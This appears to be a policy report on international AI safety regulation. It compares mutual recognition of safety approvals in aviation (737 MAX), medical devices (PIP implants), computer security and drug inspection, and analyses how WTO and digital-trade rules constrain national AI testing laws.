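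Abiri acknowledges that bad rules can be expensive, citing American banking rules that cost the industry over $50 billion a year and fell hardest on small banks. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, a 2025 position paper that defends the AI Act, argues that good regulation helps innovation by giving customers a reason to trust the product. This is plausible for medical software, whose buyers need proof that it works, but less convincing for a chatbot that millions of people already use without asking how its developer tested it.

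On security, supporters of deregulation argue that the strongest country can deter its enemies. Abiri replies that a model released without safeguards also helps those enemies, who can use it for cyberattacks or bioweapons. He adds that rivals will soon have the same abilities anyway. His reply is more convincing for models that companies sell or publish than for secret military systems, although an accident with a secret system could still harm the country that built it.

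Abiri's argument implies that countries don't face a prisoner's dilemma, although his title suggests that they do. Suppose a country gets 2.5 instead of 4 when it alone is lax, because its lead soon disappears and the accidents remain, and 2.5 instead of 1 when it alone is strict, because few developers leave. Strict rules are then better for each country whether the other is strict (3 against 2.5) or lax (2.5 against 2), so each government should adopt them without waiting for a treaty.

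Governments act on the payoffs they expect, though. As long as Washington and Beijing think the country with laxer rules gets a payoff of 4, a binding minimum standard could help both, but each would have to trust the other to keep to it. Abiri reports that American officials reject strict international limits on frontier models because they expect authoritarian rivals to ignore them, while China opposes any framework that might hold back its progress. The two countries have split even over a voluntary statement. According to Crum, China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused.

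A group of other countries could agree on a minimum safety standard without the United States or China, but it would not directly bind developers in those two countries. To influence those developers, the group would have to bar models that fell short from its members' markets, and those markets together would have to be large enough that developers would rather comply than leave.

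## What happened when other industries recognised foreign safety approvals?

Mutual recognition has reduced duplicate work without obvious harm for radio equipment and, since 2017, for drug factories. In aviation and medical devices, many countries relied on the same failed check, so a danger it missed reached all of them. The successful agreements mostly covered products that change slowly, and regulators had good grounds to trust the foreign assessors before relying on them. Tests of frontier AI don't yet meet either condition well.

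### The Boeing 737 MAX

The country where a company designs an airliner certifies the design. Other countries then *validate* the certificate by checking selected features and issuing their own approval. Since 2011 a safety agreement has governed how closely the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examines aircraft certified by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). EASA does less work this way but still makes the final decision.

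In June 2012 Boeing asked both agencies to approve the 737 MAX, a new version of an airliner from the 1960s, and both approved it in March 2017. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that its engineers had concentrated on the features highlighted to them as new, such as the engines and cockpit displays. Nobody had adequately highlighted the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A false high reading could make MCAS force the nose down repeatedly.

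After two crashes, the FAA set up an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA didn't understand the system well either. The FAA had left a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate work this way, and the panel didn't consider the practice unsafe in itself. But it found that the FAA had too few specialists on the project, and that there were signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who gave the approvals.

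Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and later adapted it for low speeds, which made a fairly mild system much more aggressive. The certification documents didn't reflect the change. References to MCAS were removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA group that assesses training needs wasn't fully aware of it. Indonesian investigators later found that Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major" when it could have chosen "hazardous" or "catastrophic", and the lower rating allowed a less rigorous analysis.

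Europe's approval relied on the same incomplete description of MCAS as the first approval, so it added little protection as a second opinion on that system. A second AI safety institute would likewise add little if it repeated the first one's test with the same flawed method.

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a procedure for repeated nose-down movements, and EASA endorsed the order the same day. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its left angle-of-attack sensor had reached 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3.

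China grounded the aircraft on 11 March, EASA on 12 March, and Canada and the FAA on 13 March. The importing countries had kept the power to act on their own, and China and Europe used it before the United States, which had certified the aircraft, grounded it. But for four months after the first crash, Europe had accepted the American remedy as well as the American certificate.

The international panel included experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia and the EU. One of its criticisms applies to harmonised rules as well as to American oversight. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that updates an old design can hold some parts of it to older regulations, and some of the regulations used for the 737 MAX dated from 1967. The panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, which worked for individual changes but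 didn't adequately cover how changes add up, how systems affect one another or how pilots cope. Other authorities use a harmonised version of the rule, so a European engineer who applied it correctly could have overlooked the same interactions. The panel recommended that the FAA and its foreign counterparts revise it together.

EASA then carried out its own review, which it said took around 20 experts about 20 months (EASA, 2020). They flew the aircraft, ran simulator sessions and audited Boeing and the supplier of the flight control computer. They found that a fault in one bundle of wires could move the stabiliser without a command, a risk that the original certification should have eliminated. Some simulator results also differed from Boeing's documents.

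Before the Boeing 737 MAX could fly again in Europe, EASA required new software, separated wiring and extra pilot training. It also banned the aircraft from using a type of high-precision navigation, because the results of EASA's sensor-failure tests hadn't fully met its safety objective. The FAA published its approval on 20 November 2020, and EASA cleared the aircraft about ten weeks later, on 27 January 2021.

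EASA reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX independently, but worked with the American, Canadian and Brazilian authorities. When the pandemic limited its access to Boeing's simulator, it relied partly on their tests for one type of failure. Britain, which had just left EASA, used it as a technical agent but reviewed its work, according to Mining Weekly's *Boeing 737 MAX cleared to return to service by European aviation regulators*.

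AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that EASA's head, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the 2011 agreement had gradually reduced his agency's involvement in American projects. He said EASA would now act more independently. Europe kept the agreement and planned to check more of the work done under it.

### Breast implants and a fictitious hip

A medical device, such as the Singaporean scan reader from the earlier example, needs approval from only one notified body. The manufacturer chooses the body, whose CE mark is valid in every EU member state, according to The Irish Times' *Medical devices often allowed onto market without human tests*.

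The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used the German firm TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. PIP declared that it filled its breast implants with approved medical silicone, but used industrial silicone in many of them. The European Commission's *Medical devices* (2012) puts worldwide sales at about 400,000 implants. Around 40,000 women in Britain had received them, as had 30,000 in France, 10,000 in Spain and 7,500 in Germany.

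An investigation uncovered the fraud in 2010, after an unusual number of implants had ruptured soon after surgery. *MRI for PIP implant rupture* (Helyar, McWilliams and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the scans of 145 patients at a London hospital and found ruptures in 30, only four of whom had symptoms. In early 2012, the EU's scientific advisers considered the evidence too limited for firm conclusions about the health risk.

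TÜV Rheinland could have spotted the fraud by comparing how much approved gel PIP bought with how many implants it made. A French appeals court ruled in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed the discrepancy, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). But the EU's Court of Justice held in its *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that, under the law in force at the time, a notified body such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. It had to investigate only if it saw evidence that a device might break the rules.

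The lawsuits have produced mixed rulings since. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) says that French criminal courts recognised the firm as a victim of the fraud, and that in May 2023 the supreme court wholly or partly overturned several appeal judgments from 2021. Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024) reports a later order for the firm to compensate 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs.

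Recognition didn't cause the fraud, and a British notified body with the same duties might have believed the same documents. But under recognition, one firm's examination decided approval for every member state. AI developers could deceive an assessor in much the same way, by submitting one version of a model for testing and selling another. Frequent updates could also leave the model on sale different from the one tested, without any dishonesty.

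In the PIP case, the manufacturer lied. Later in 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested how notified bodies would treat a manufacturer that admitted its product was dangerous. They invented a metal hip implant based on a recalled product and wrote in its file that tests had shown potentially toxic levels of metal in the body. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012).

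Some notified bodies were willing to leave out crucial tests, and only a few said they would insist on a clinical study. They charged between €2,750 and €50,000 for a certificate, and competed on price, speed and the success rates they promised. ITC, a Czech notified body, told the reporters that it was on the side of manufacturers, "not on the side of patients".

The fictitious hip never got a final certificate. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* describes the approvals in Slovakia and the Czech Republic as provisional. In Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*, ITC said it had complied with the law, and SGS, another certification company, said its technical review would have caught the problem. The journalists therefore showed that several notified bodies were eager for the business, but not how many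 would have let the hip reach patients.

A few lenient notified bodies can do a lot of damage because manufacturers can choose among them, and Europe had more than 70 in 2012. Suppose each body has an independent 5% chance of approving a dangerous implant. A manufacturer that can apply to ten in turn has a 40% chance of getting the implant approved (1 − 0.95¹⁰). One that already knows which body is the most lenient can apply there first and need fewer attempts.

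British MPs called this practice "forum shopping". According to the UK Parliament's *Tighten safety on medical implants* (2012), they wanted a public record of every approach from a manufacturer to a notified body, so that a notified body would know if others had already turned the product away. A country that relies on foreign approvals also needs foreign reports of injuries, and the MPs criticised the British regulator for reacting slowly to reports of problems with metal hips in Australia.

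### The repair of the device law

The European Parliament's *Resolution on defective silicone gel breast implants made by French company PIP* (2012) called for official authorisation of riskier devices before sale, a single European database and unannounced inspections at least once a year. The EU kept commercial notified bodies but supervised them much more closely. Teams from several countries began examining them jointly. By April 2014 the teams had carried out five mandatory assessments, one of which ended in a negative decision, according to FDAnews' *Report Shows Strides in Implementing EU Joint Action Plan on Devices*.

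The number of notified bodies fell from 75 to 58 over several years, which *The need for action by evaluators and decision makers in Europe* attributes to the scrutiny that followed the hip investigation. A new law, the Medical Devices Regulation, then made all of them reapply under stricter rules. It also requires them to audit manufacturers without warning at least once every five years, far less often than the European Parliament had wanted.

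The EU's medical device regulation took effect in May 2021, more than a decade after the PIP breast implant fraud was discovered. By February 2020, only 11 notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices, had qualified under it. The EU had removed weak assessors faster than it could replace them with good ones, and the shortage created a queue. According to a proposal to revise the law, published by the Council of the European Union, the number of notified bodies has since risen to 51, and the EU extended the transition because essential devices might otherwise have disappeared from the market.

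The law is still changing. In May 2026 the European Commission set uniform procedures and deadlines for notified bodies (Eglovitch, 2026, *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies*). The Commission also wants to relax some duties to monitor devices after sale. The notified bodies' association has warned that this could endanger patients (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR, IVDR revision*). Its members earn money from this monitoring, so they have an interest in keeping it, but monitoring after sale also exposed PIP.

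### Computer security and the Common Criteria

Computer security is the closest of these cases to AI, because evaluators must judge how well a complex product would withstand an intelligent attacker. The *Common Criteria* are an international standard for these evaluations, and governments rely on them when buying products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory examines the product, and a national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The other members of the mutual recognition arrangement then accept that certificate.

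The standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means a deeper evaluation, not necessarily a product that is harder to attack. At EAL2, evaluators study the basic design, run tests and look for obvious weaknesses. At EAL4, they also examine source code and how the developer builds the product.

From 2000, members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accepted one another's security certificates for IT products up to a level called EAL4. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached that level in 2002, but it was evaluated on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer security researcher, argued at the time that buyers could therefore learn very little from the certificate about the security of a computer connected to the internet. Another product could get the same EAL4 rating for withstanding much more serious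 attackers.

Deeper evaluations also left more to the evaluators' judgement. Two laboratories could examine the same product at EAL4 and disagree about whether a weakness mattered, and a foreign buyer could not easily tell which was right. The evaluations took so long that a developer might have replaced the product by the time the certificate arrived. The United States stopped relying on general EAL4 evaluations in its own scheme and began using standard requirements for each type of product.

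In 2014 the members adopted this approach for the whole arrangement. They now have to accept certificates only up to EAL2, unless the laboratory used a *collaborative protection profile*, which sets out the threats, security requirements and tests for one type of product, such as a network device. Governments, laboratories and companies write these profiles together. Because every laboratory using a profile does much the same work, members can recognise results above EAL2.

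Members can still demand deeper tests at home, and smaller groups of members can recognise each other's certificates for deeper tests. Several European countries continued to accept EAL4 certificates from one another, and higher ones for smart cards and a few similar products that their evaluators had long shared experience with. Members of the wider arrangement also regularly inspect each other's certification bodies, and may refuse a certificate on national security grounds.

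One drawback is that developers may not pay for an examination that foreign buyers needn't recognise. If EAL2 certification gives access to more than twenty countries and EAL4 gives only slightly more access, many will stop at EAL2. Each country's law still allows deeper examinations, but fewer products on the market will have had one. The members accepted this because they thought comparable results at a lower level were more useful than deeper results they couldn't compare.

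### The 1998 agreement between the United States and the EU

The agreement the United States and the EU signed in 1998 is a useful comparison because the same two governments tried recognition in six areas at once: telecoms equipment, electromagnetic compatibility, electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices and drug factories.

Mutual recognition worked well for telecoms equipment and for electromagnetic compatibility, which concerns whether a device interferes with others. Laboratories can measure radio emissions consistently. The American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, was also handing much of its own approval work to private certifiers at the time, so accepting a qualified European certifier was a small additional step.

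The electrical safety part of the agreement never worked, even though electrical safety tests are at least as stable as radio tests. In American workplaces, many kinds of electrical equipment need approval from a laboratory that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has recognised. European negotiators expected OSHA to accept laboratories nominated by European authorities. OSHA maintained that American law required it to assess each laboratory itself, and by 2003 the EU had suspended this part of the agreement.

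American companies had little reason to press OSHA to change its mind. For most electrical goods, the EU already accepted the manufacturer's own declaration, so American exporters didn't need an outside certificate. American laboratories would have gained European competitors. The negotiators had made a promise on OSHA's behalf that OSHA didn't want to keep and didn't believe it had the legal power to keep.

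For drugs, the agreement was meant to stop American and European inspectors from visiting the same factories. The two sides gave themselves three years to decide whether their inspection systems were equivalent, and the period ended in 2001 without a decision. The EU has no single inspectorate, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to judge many national ones, and it wouldn't rely on any it hadn't examined.

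Two changes revived the plan. More medicines and ingredients were coming from countries such as India and China, where both sides wanted to send more inspectors. In 2012 Congress also gave the FDA clearer authority to rely on foreign inspections. From 2014 FDA staff observed European inspectorates auditing one another, so they saw both the inspectors and the system meant to catch the inspectors' mistakes.

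The revised arrangement began to operate in November 2017 with eight European inspectorates, nineteen years after the original signature. The FDA added the others as it finished assessing them, and by July 2019 it had recognised the inspectorates of all 28 member states. Both sides can still inspect a factory themselves. This approach took a long time, but Europe's weaker inspectorates didn't delay recognition of the stronger ones, and the FDA never had to rely on an authority it hadn't assessed.

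### Australia and New Zealand

Australia and New Zealand have gone further than any of these arrangements by accepting each other's rules for most goods since 1998, though with many exceptions. Firearms, for example, are permanently exempt, and the two countries made special exemptions for medicines, hazardous substances, road vehicles and several other products. Either country can also suspend recognition of a particular good for up to twelve months on health, safety or environmental grounds while ministers seek a lasting solution.

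The two governments spent years trying to bring medicines into the arrangement by setting up a joint regulator, but gave up in 2014. Even neighbours with such similar laws couldn't agree on who should approve a medicine, so governments would probably want an exemption for high-risk AI as well.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

| Case | Similar institutions | Stable product and tests | Checks on foreign assessors or authorities | Result |
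|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio equipment, US and EU | Yes, in this area | Yes | Yes | Works |
| Drug factories, US and EU | Yes, after long review | Mostly | Thorough | Works since 2017 |
| Trans-Tasman goods | Very similar | Mostly | Limited | Works, with exemptions |
| Electrical safety, US and EU | No | Yes | OSHA insisted on its own | Never worked |
| Common Criteria | Partly | No | Regular | Members narrowed it |
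| European devices before the reforms | Uneven | Mixed | Weak | Missed dangers |
| 737 MAX | Yes | Mostly, but MCAS was new | Long experience, little checking of MCAS | Missed danger |

None of the three conditions guarantees success. The FAA and EASA were similar, experienced authorities, and their familiarity with each other may have made Europe less inclined to look closely. Electrical safety had stable tests but no willing regulator. The successful arrangements met all three conditions to a reasonable degree, and the Trans-Tasman arrangement made up for limited checking with very similar institutions and a long list of exemptions.

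The institutions that test AI differ a great deal. The EU's AI Office enforces a law, while Britain's AISI depends on developers' consent. AISI and its American counterpart have the skills to understand each other's work, but the dispute of September 2026 showed that a country relying on AISI could not count on it keeping its access.

AI does even worse on stability. Radio engineers can use the same measurement for years, while AISI's hardest cyber range stopped distinguishing between the best models almost as soon as AISI began to use it. Some parts of AI safety change more slowly, such as how a developer protects model weights from theft or reports serious incidents. Governments could start by recognising each other's assessments of these, as the Common Criteria members did with shallower evaluations and standard product types. Governments most want to know whether a frontier model could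 cause a catastrophe, but testing for that is more like an EAL4 evaluation because it depends so heavily on the tester's skill and judgement.

The institutes' joint exercises were a step towards inspecting one another, but they examined only tests of models. A country deciding whether to rely on a foreign institute would also need to know whether that institute has enough staff, resists political pressure and gets the model versions it asks for. The FDA took years to answer such questions about European inspectorates whose work it already knew. AI safety institutes are much younger, and some have had little chance to build a record.

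Recognition in these industries also depended on finding mistakes after approval. Ruptures exposed the faults in PIP's breast implants, and in 2010 a register of hip operations in England and Wales showed that many patients with a metal hip needed a second operation. Authorities could then withdraw the implants and ground the aircraft. A developer can switch off a faulty online model just as quickly, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so a foreign test of such a model would have to find its faults before release.

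### How far the cases can be trusted

These cases are a poor sample of all recognition agreements, because investigators write long reports about crashes and frauds but not about products that were certified correctly. The international panel on the 737 MAX noted that, under the certification system it was criticising, airliners had averaged only one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. The PIP scandal involved one manufacturer in a market with over 500,000 devices.

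Success is just as hard to establish. The absence of a known disaster since 2017 doesn't prove that recognising foreign drug inspections is safe, since a missed fault in a factory might harm patients without anyone tracing the harm back to it. Recognition may have worked for radio equipment because it is less dangerous than an airliner. But we can't tell from these cases whether lower danger, similar institutions or stable tests made the difference, because the same agreements often had all three.

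It is also unclear what would have happened without recognition. American passengers flew on the 737 MAX because their own regulator had approved it, not because of a foreign certificate. EASA found the wiring fault in a review that began after two crashes had shown where to look, and a fuller review in 2016 might still have missed MCAS. One of the metal hips recalled in 2010 had passed review by both the FDA and a European notified body.

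PIP comes closest to a natural comparison. In 2000, shortly before the silicone fraud, the FDA inspected PIP's French factory, which was then exporting saltwater-filled implants to the United States, and sent the company a warning about its manufacturing. PIP's American sales ended, while its European sales went on for another decade. This is limited evidence for the value of a country doing its own inspections, because the United States had also restricted silicone implants of every make since 1992. American women would probably have avoided PIP's silicone implants even if the FDA had never visited the factory.

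## Can trade agreements stop a country from imposing its own AI safety rules?

Trade agreements can't cancel a country's AI safety rules, but they can give other governments grounds to challenge them. Under the main treaty on product rules, a country may be as cautious as it likes if it can justify its rules and applies them to its own firms too. Clauses that protect software source code cover much less, but they have already helped narrow an inspection power in the EU AI Act. Governments can also threaten tariffs without showing that anyone broke a treaty. So far the United States has aimed such threats mostly at digital taxes and platform rules.

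### Which clauses bind

The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade doesn't require members to regulate AI. A government can use it to challenge a foreign rule for being too strict, but not for being too weak, so the agreement doesn't directly prevent a race to the bottom.

| Article | What it asks of a member | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Treat imports no worse than similar domestic products | Binding |
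| 2.2 | Restrict trade no more than a legitimate aim requires | Binding |
| 2.4 | Base rules on relevant international standards | Binding, unless the standard wouldn't achieve the aim |
| 2.5 | Explain a rule on request; following an international standard earns a presumption | The explanation is binding, the presumption is a reward |
| 2.7 | Consider accepting foreign rules as equivalent | Must consider, may refuse |
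| 5.1.2 | Make assessments no stricter than adequate confidence requires | Binding |
| 6.1 | Accept foreign assessments that give equivalent assurance | Binding where possible, once the member is satisfied |
| 6.3 | Negotiate recognition agreements | Encouragement only |

Article 2.2 forbids rules that are "more trade-restrictive than necessary to fulfil a legitimate objective". The objectives it names include national security and human health or safety, and governments may add others. Under the preamble, countries may protect people at the levels they consider appropriate. An exporter's government therefore has to show that some other measure would protect people just as well and restrict trade less. It can't win by arguing that the importing country should tolerate more risk.

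Under Article 2.4, members must use a relevant international standard as a basis for their rules unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for their purpose. Under Article 2.5, WTO judges presume that a rule isn't an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it is in accordance with such a standard and serves one of the aims named in Article 2.2. Another government can try to prove otherwise.

A WTO panel interpreted this presumption in a dispute over Australia's plain tobacco packaging. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) explains that a country claiming the presumption must prove that it meets every condition, and that borrowing parts of the standard isn't enough. The presumption also doesn't cover conformity assessment procedures, which is a serious gap for AI because so much AI regulation consists of testing.

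A standard counts as international only if the body that issues it is open to all WTO members. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels, held that a country that wants to join must get an invitation automatically. ISO would probably meet this test. The ten-member network of AI safety institutes, which issued a testing guide, probably wouldn't, and neither would CEN and CENELEC, the regional bodies behind EN 18286. A government could still copy these documents, but it would get no legal presumption in its favor.

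Even a body open to everyone may have few members from poorer countries. Da Fonseca Azevedo reports that Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and South Asia have little representation on the ISO and IEC committee for AI. Under Article 12.4, other members shouldn't expect developing countries to use standards that don't suit their needs, so Kenya has more freedom than Germany to depart from an ISO standard on AI.

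Articles 2.7 and 6.1 let the importing country decide whether to grant recognition, so the EU could reject Singapore's assessments of medical AI if it wasn't satisfied that the assessors were competent.

### Is an AI model a good or a service?

The agreement on technical barriers excludes services, and WTO members haven't decided whether an AI model counts as a service. A hospital scanner with built-in AI is a good. A chatbot that runs on a foreign company's servers looks more like a service. A model that customers download is harder to classify, because they get a copy to keep but nothing physical crosses the border.

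According to da Fonseca Azevedo, governments are avoiding the question of whether trade law should treat AI as a good, a service or intellectual property. When the EU notified the WTO of its draft AI Act in 2021, it filed the law under information technology. Kenya filed a code of practice for AI under electrical machinery. In 2003 South Korea argued that one of its wireless internet standards belonged under the services agreement, but Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements*, found no recent objections of this kind. A government facing a formal lawsuit might well revive the argument.

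The agreement may not cover every AI rule, even if AI models count as goods. To be a technical regulation under the agreement, a rule must be mandatory, apply to an identifiable product and set out that product's characteristics. A limit on how many tumours an AI system may miss when reading scans fits this definition easily, but a duty to protect a model's weights from theft fits less well because it governs the developer's conduct. In a dispute over seal products, the Appellate Body required a sufficient connection between a production method and the product's characteristics, but declined to say what counts as sufficient.

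If a model is a service, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) applies. Each member lists the sectors it has opened to foreign suppliers, and most of Article VI, on domestic regulation, applies only in those sectors. In them, a member must administer its rules reasonably, objectively and impartially. Its licensing requirements and technical standards also mustn't undermine its commitments by being vague or more burdensome than the quality of the service requires. A complaint about such a requirement or standard succeeds only if nobody could reasonably have expected it when the member made the commitment. This condition would favour the complaining country, because many commitments date from the 1990s, when few officials could have expected governments to test chatbots for knowledge of bioweapons.

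Old commitments can also cover more than a government intended. In a dispute over online gambling that ended in 2005, Antigua showed that the United States had opened its market to gambling when it listed "other recreational services" in its trade commitments. The WTO panel also treated delivery over the internet like any other form of delivery. A country that opened its computer services sector in the 1990s may also have opened its market to AI models.

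Article VII of GATS lets members recognise foreign licences and certificates, through an agreement or on their own, but doesn't oblige them to. A member that recognises one country's certificates must give other countries an adequate opportunity to negotiate a similar deal or to show that their certificates are as good. If the EU recognised Singapore's certificates for AI companies, it would have to give Kenya that opportunity. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade only encourages members to let others join their recognition arrangements. But Article VII covers the certification of suppliers, so it doesn't fit a certificate for a single AI model well.

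### A complaint about strict pre-release testing

Suppose ISO publishes a standard that calls for developers to test frontier models for dangerous cyber abilities with the safeguards on. Country A also requires its own institute to test any such model for six weeks with the safeguards off before it goes on sale. Country B, where one of the developers is based, complains to the WTO.

A might first argue that the model is a service in a sector A never opened. If the panel agrees, B loses most of its case. If the panel treats the model as a good, the two sides will then dispute which articles apply. A ban on models that can break into a well-defended network would be a technical regulation. The six-week test is probably a conformity assessment procedure, which Article 5 governs.

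Under Article 5, A's test may be no stricter than necessary to give A "adequate confidence" that a model meets its rule, taking into account the harm a dangerous model could do. When a developer changes its product, A may check only what it needs to determine whether the product still meets the rule, so B would have a good argument against repeating the full six-week test after every minor update. A may also carry out reasonable spot checks once the model is on sale.

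B next argues that A ignored the ISO standard. A replies that it used the ISO test as a basis and added a second test, because safeguards don't help once someone has stolen the model and removed them. Article 5 lets a country depart from international guidance that is inappropriate for it, including for reasons of safety or national security, as long as it explains why when asked.

If the panel applied Article 2.4 instead, B would have to prove that the ISO standard could achieve A's aim by itself. The Appellate Body put this burden on the complaining country in a 2002 case about sardines. Peru won that case because the EU's rule contradicted the international standard, which let sellers call a Peruvian species "sardines" if they added a qualifier such as its origin. The EU reserved the name for a European species. A's rule adds to the ISO standard without contradicting it, so A is in a better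 position than the EU was.

Judges then compare A's rule with the alternatives B proposes. Suppose A's test would catch 18 out of 20 dangerous models and the ISO test would catch 12. The ISO test is quicker and cheaper, but it doesn't protect people equally well. B has a better argument if its own institute already tests models with the safeguards off and also catches 18, because A could then get the same protection by accepting B's results. But if B keeps its methods and logs secret, A can reasonably say that it can't verify that the two tests are equivalent.

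A is most likely to lose if it treats its own developers better than foreign ones. In 2012 the United States lost a case over its ban on clove cigarettes, most of which came from Indonesia, because it still allowed menthol cigarettes, which were mostly American. It lost even though the judges accepted that discouraging young people from smoking was a legitimate aim. A would run a similar risk if it exempted a domestic developer, or if it had no safety reason for a threshold that caught only foreign models.

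Country A would probably win a WTO dispute if it tested all developers the same way, considered foreign test results fairly, and had evidence that its test finds dangers the ISO test misses. This is a guess, since no WTO panel seems to have ruled on an AI safety law. That evidence might be hard to get, because nobody knows how many dangerous models a frontier evaluation misses.

### Safety and security exceptions

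Safety is a legitimate aim under Article 2.2 of the agreement on technical barriers, so it needs no separate exception there. The services agreement, GATS, has an exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health. A country can rely on that exception only if its measure doesn't discriminate arbitrarily between countries or use safety as a cover for protecting its own firms.

The security exceptions in GATS and in the WTO's general agreement on goods let a country take action that it "considers necessary" for its essential security, but only in certain matters, such as military supplies, nuclear materials, and war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019, a panel ruled in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia that judges may check whether such an emergency exists. Routine peacetime testing of commercial AI models might not qualify for these exceptions.

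It is also unclear whether these exceptions apply to the agreement on technical barriers. Country A would do better to present national security as the aim of its rule and show that the test is necessary. In 2010, India claimed that its telecoms rules fell outside the agreement because they served national security. As Lachmann recounts, the United States pointed out that the agreement already names national security among its legitimate aims. A country that invokes security therefore still has to justify the details of its rule.

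Even if A loses, its law stays in force until A changes it. A can also keep the law and accept retaliation, such as higher tariffs on its exports. It may also be able to avoid a final ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. China and the EU, but not the United States, belong to a group that has agreed on a substitute appeal procedure, so a dispute between China and the EU could still reach a final decision.

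### China's complaint about the AI Act

WTO members usually raise a *specific trade concern*, which is a question or objection to another government in a WTO committee, long before they sue. In March 2022 China raised one about the EU's draft AI Act, with eight points. It called the Act's definition of AI too broad and asked the EU to remove the authorities' power to inspect source code. In later meetings it also questioned the assessment procedures and the size of the fines. The EU answered that its definition built on the OECD's, that authorities would have to give reasons before seeing any code, and that the fines were modelled on earlier laws, including its data protection law.

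The EU gave China explanations but few visible concessions. The definition stayed broad in the final Act, and Lachmann concludes that the EU used its replies to clarify the law to others rather than to adopt their suggestions. Da Fonseca Azevedo calls the discussions superficial, but notes that governments may settle concerns privately without leaving a public record.

By summer 2025, Lachmann had counted 47 concerns about digital products in the committee on technical barriers to trade, 25 of them raised since 2020. None had become a formal dispute by the end of that year. China raised 14 of the 16 concerns about EU measures. The United States raised the other two, which were about electromagnetic equipment and event recorders in heavy vehicles, and took its objections to European AI rules outside the committee.

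Committee complaints can succeed. The WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026) reports that governments had fully or partly resolved 35% of the 241 concerns raised in a related council since 1995. Complaints about the AI Act may be less likely to succeed than most, because the EU presents the law as an expression of European values and would be embarrassed to rewrite it at China's request.

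### Source-code clauses

Many digital trade agreements forbid governments from demanding source code, the instructions that programmers write, as a condition of selling software, because companies fear that officials will pass it to local competitors. Burri (2025) notes in *Human Rights Implications of Digital Trade Law* that such rules come almost exclusively from bilateral and regional agreements, not from the WTO. The agreement between the EU and Britain, which Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez* quotes, forbids each side to make people or companies from the other hand over or reveal the source code of software they own.

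The exceptions determine what a regulator may still see:

| Agreement | Who may still demand source code, or which software the ban leaves out |
|---|---|
| EU and Britain | Courts, competition authorities, and regulators that protect the safety of users online |
| United States, Mexico and Canada | Regulators and courts, for a specific investigation, inspection, examination or proceeding |
| Trans-Pacific agreement (CPTPP) | The ban covers only mass-market software and leaves out critical infrastructure |

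Suppose an American hiring system used in Mexico rejects far more women than men. Mexico's regulator could demand the code for an investigation. If Mexico instead required every developer to hand over its code before sale, the ban on demanding code would probably apply. Mexico could call this an "examination", but the exception is for a "specific" examination, which suggests that it doesn't cover a routine check of every product. The exception is therefore more useful to regulators after a product has hurt someone than before.

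For frontier models, the source code clauses may matter less than their critics fear. AI safety institutes mostly test a model by giving it tasks while it runs, which doesn't require its source code. The clauses may also not cover model weights, since these are numbers produced by training rather than instructions written by a programmer, but this is untested. Auditors are more likely to need code for the software around the model, for example to check whether a developer's monitoring system works as described.

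The EU AI Act provides the best evidence that these clauses affect AI law. *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes* describes internal European Commission documents that Kristina Irion, a law professor in Amsterdam, obtained through a freedom of information request. The documents show that the Commission restricted access to AI source code for authorities and outside auditors because of a digital trade agreement. One note from its trade department dates from 9 April 2021, less than two weeks before the Commission proposed the Act.

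Under the final Act, authorities can still see the source code of a high-risk system, but only if they need it to assess conformity and have found other tests and documents insufficient. The Commission's own trade officials intervened before the public saw the draft, so no foreign government had to sue.

### The charge of "international preemption"

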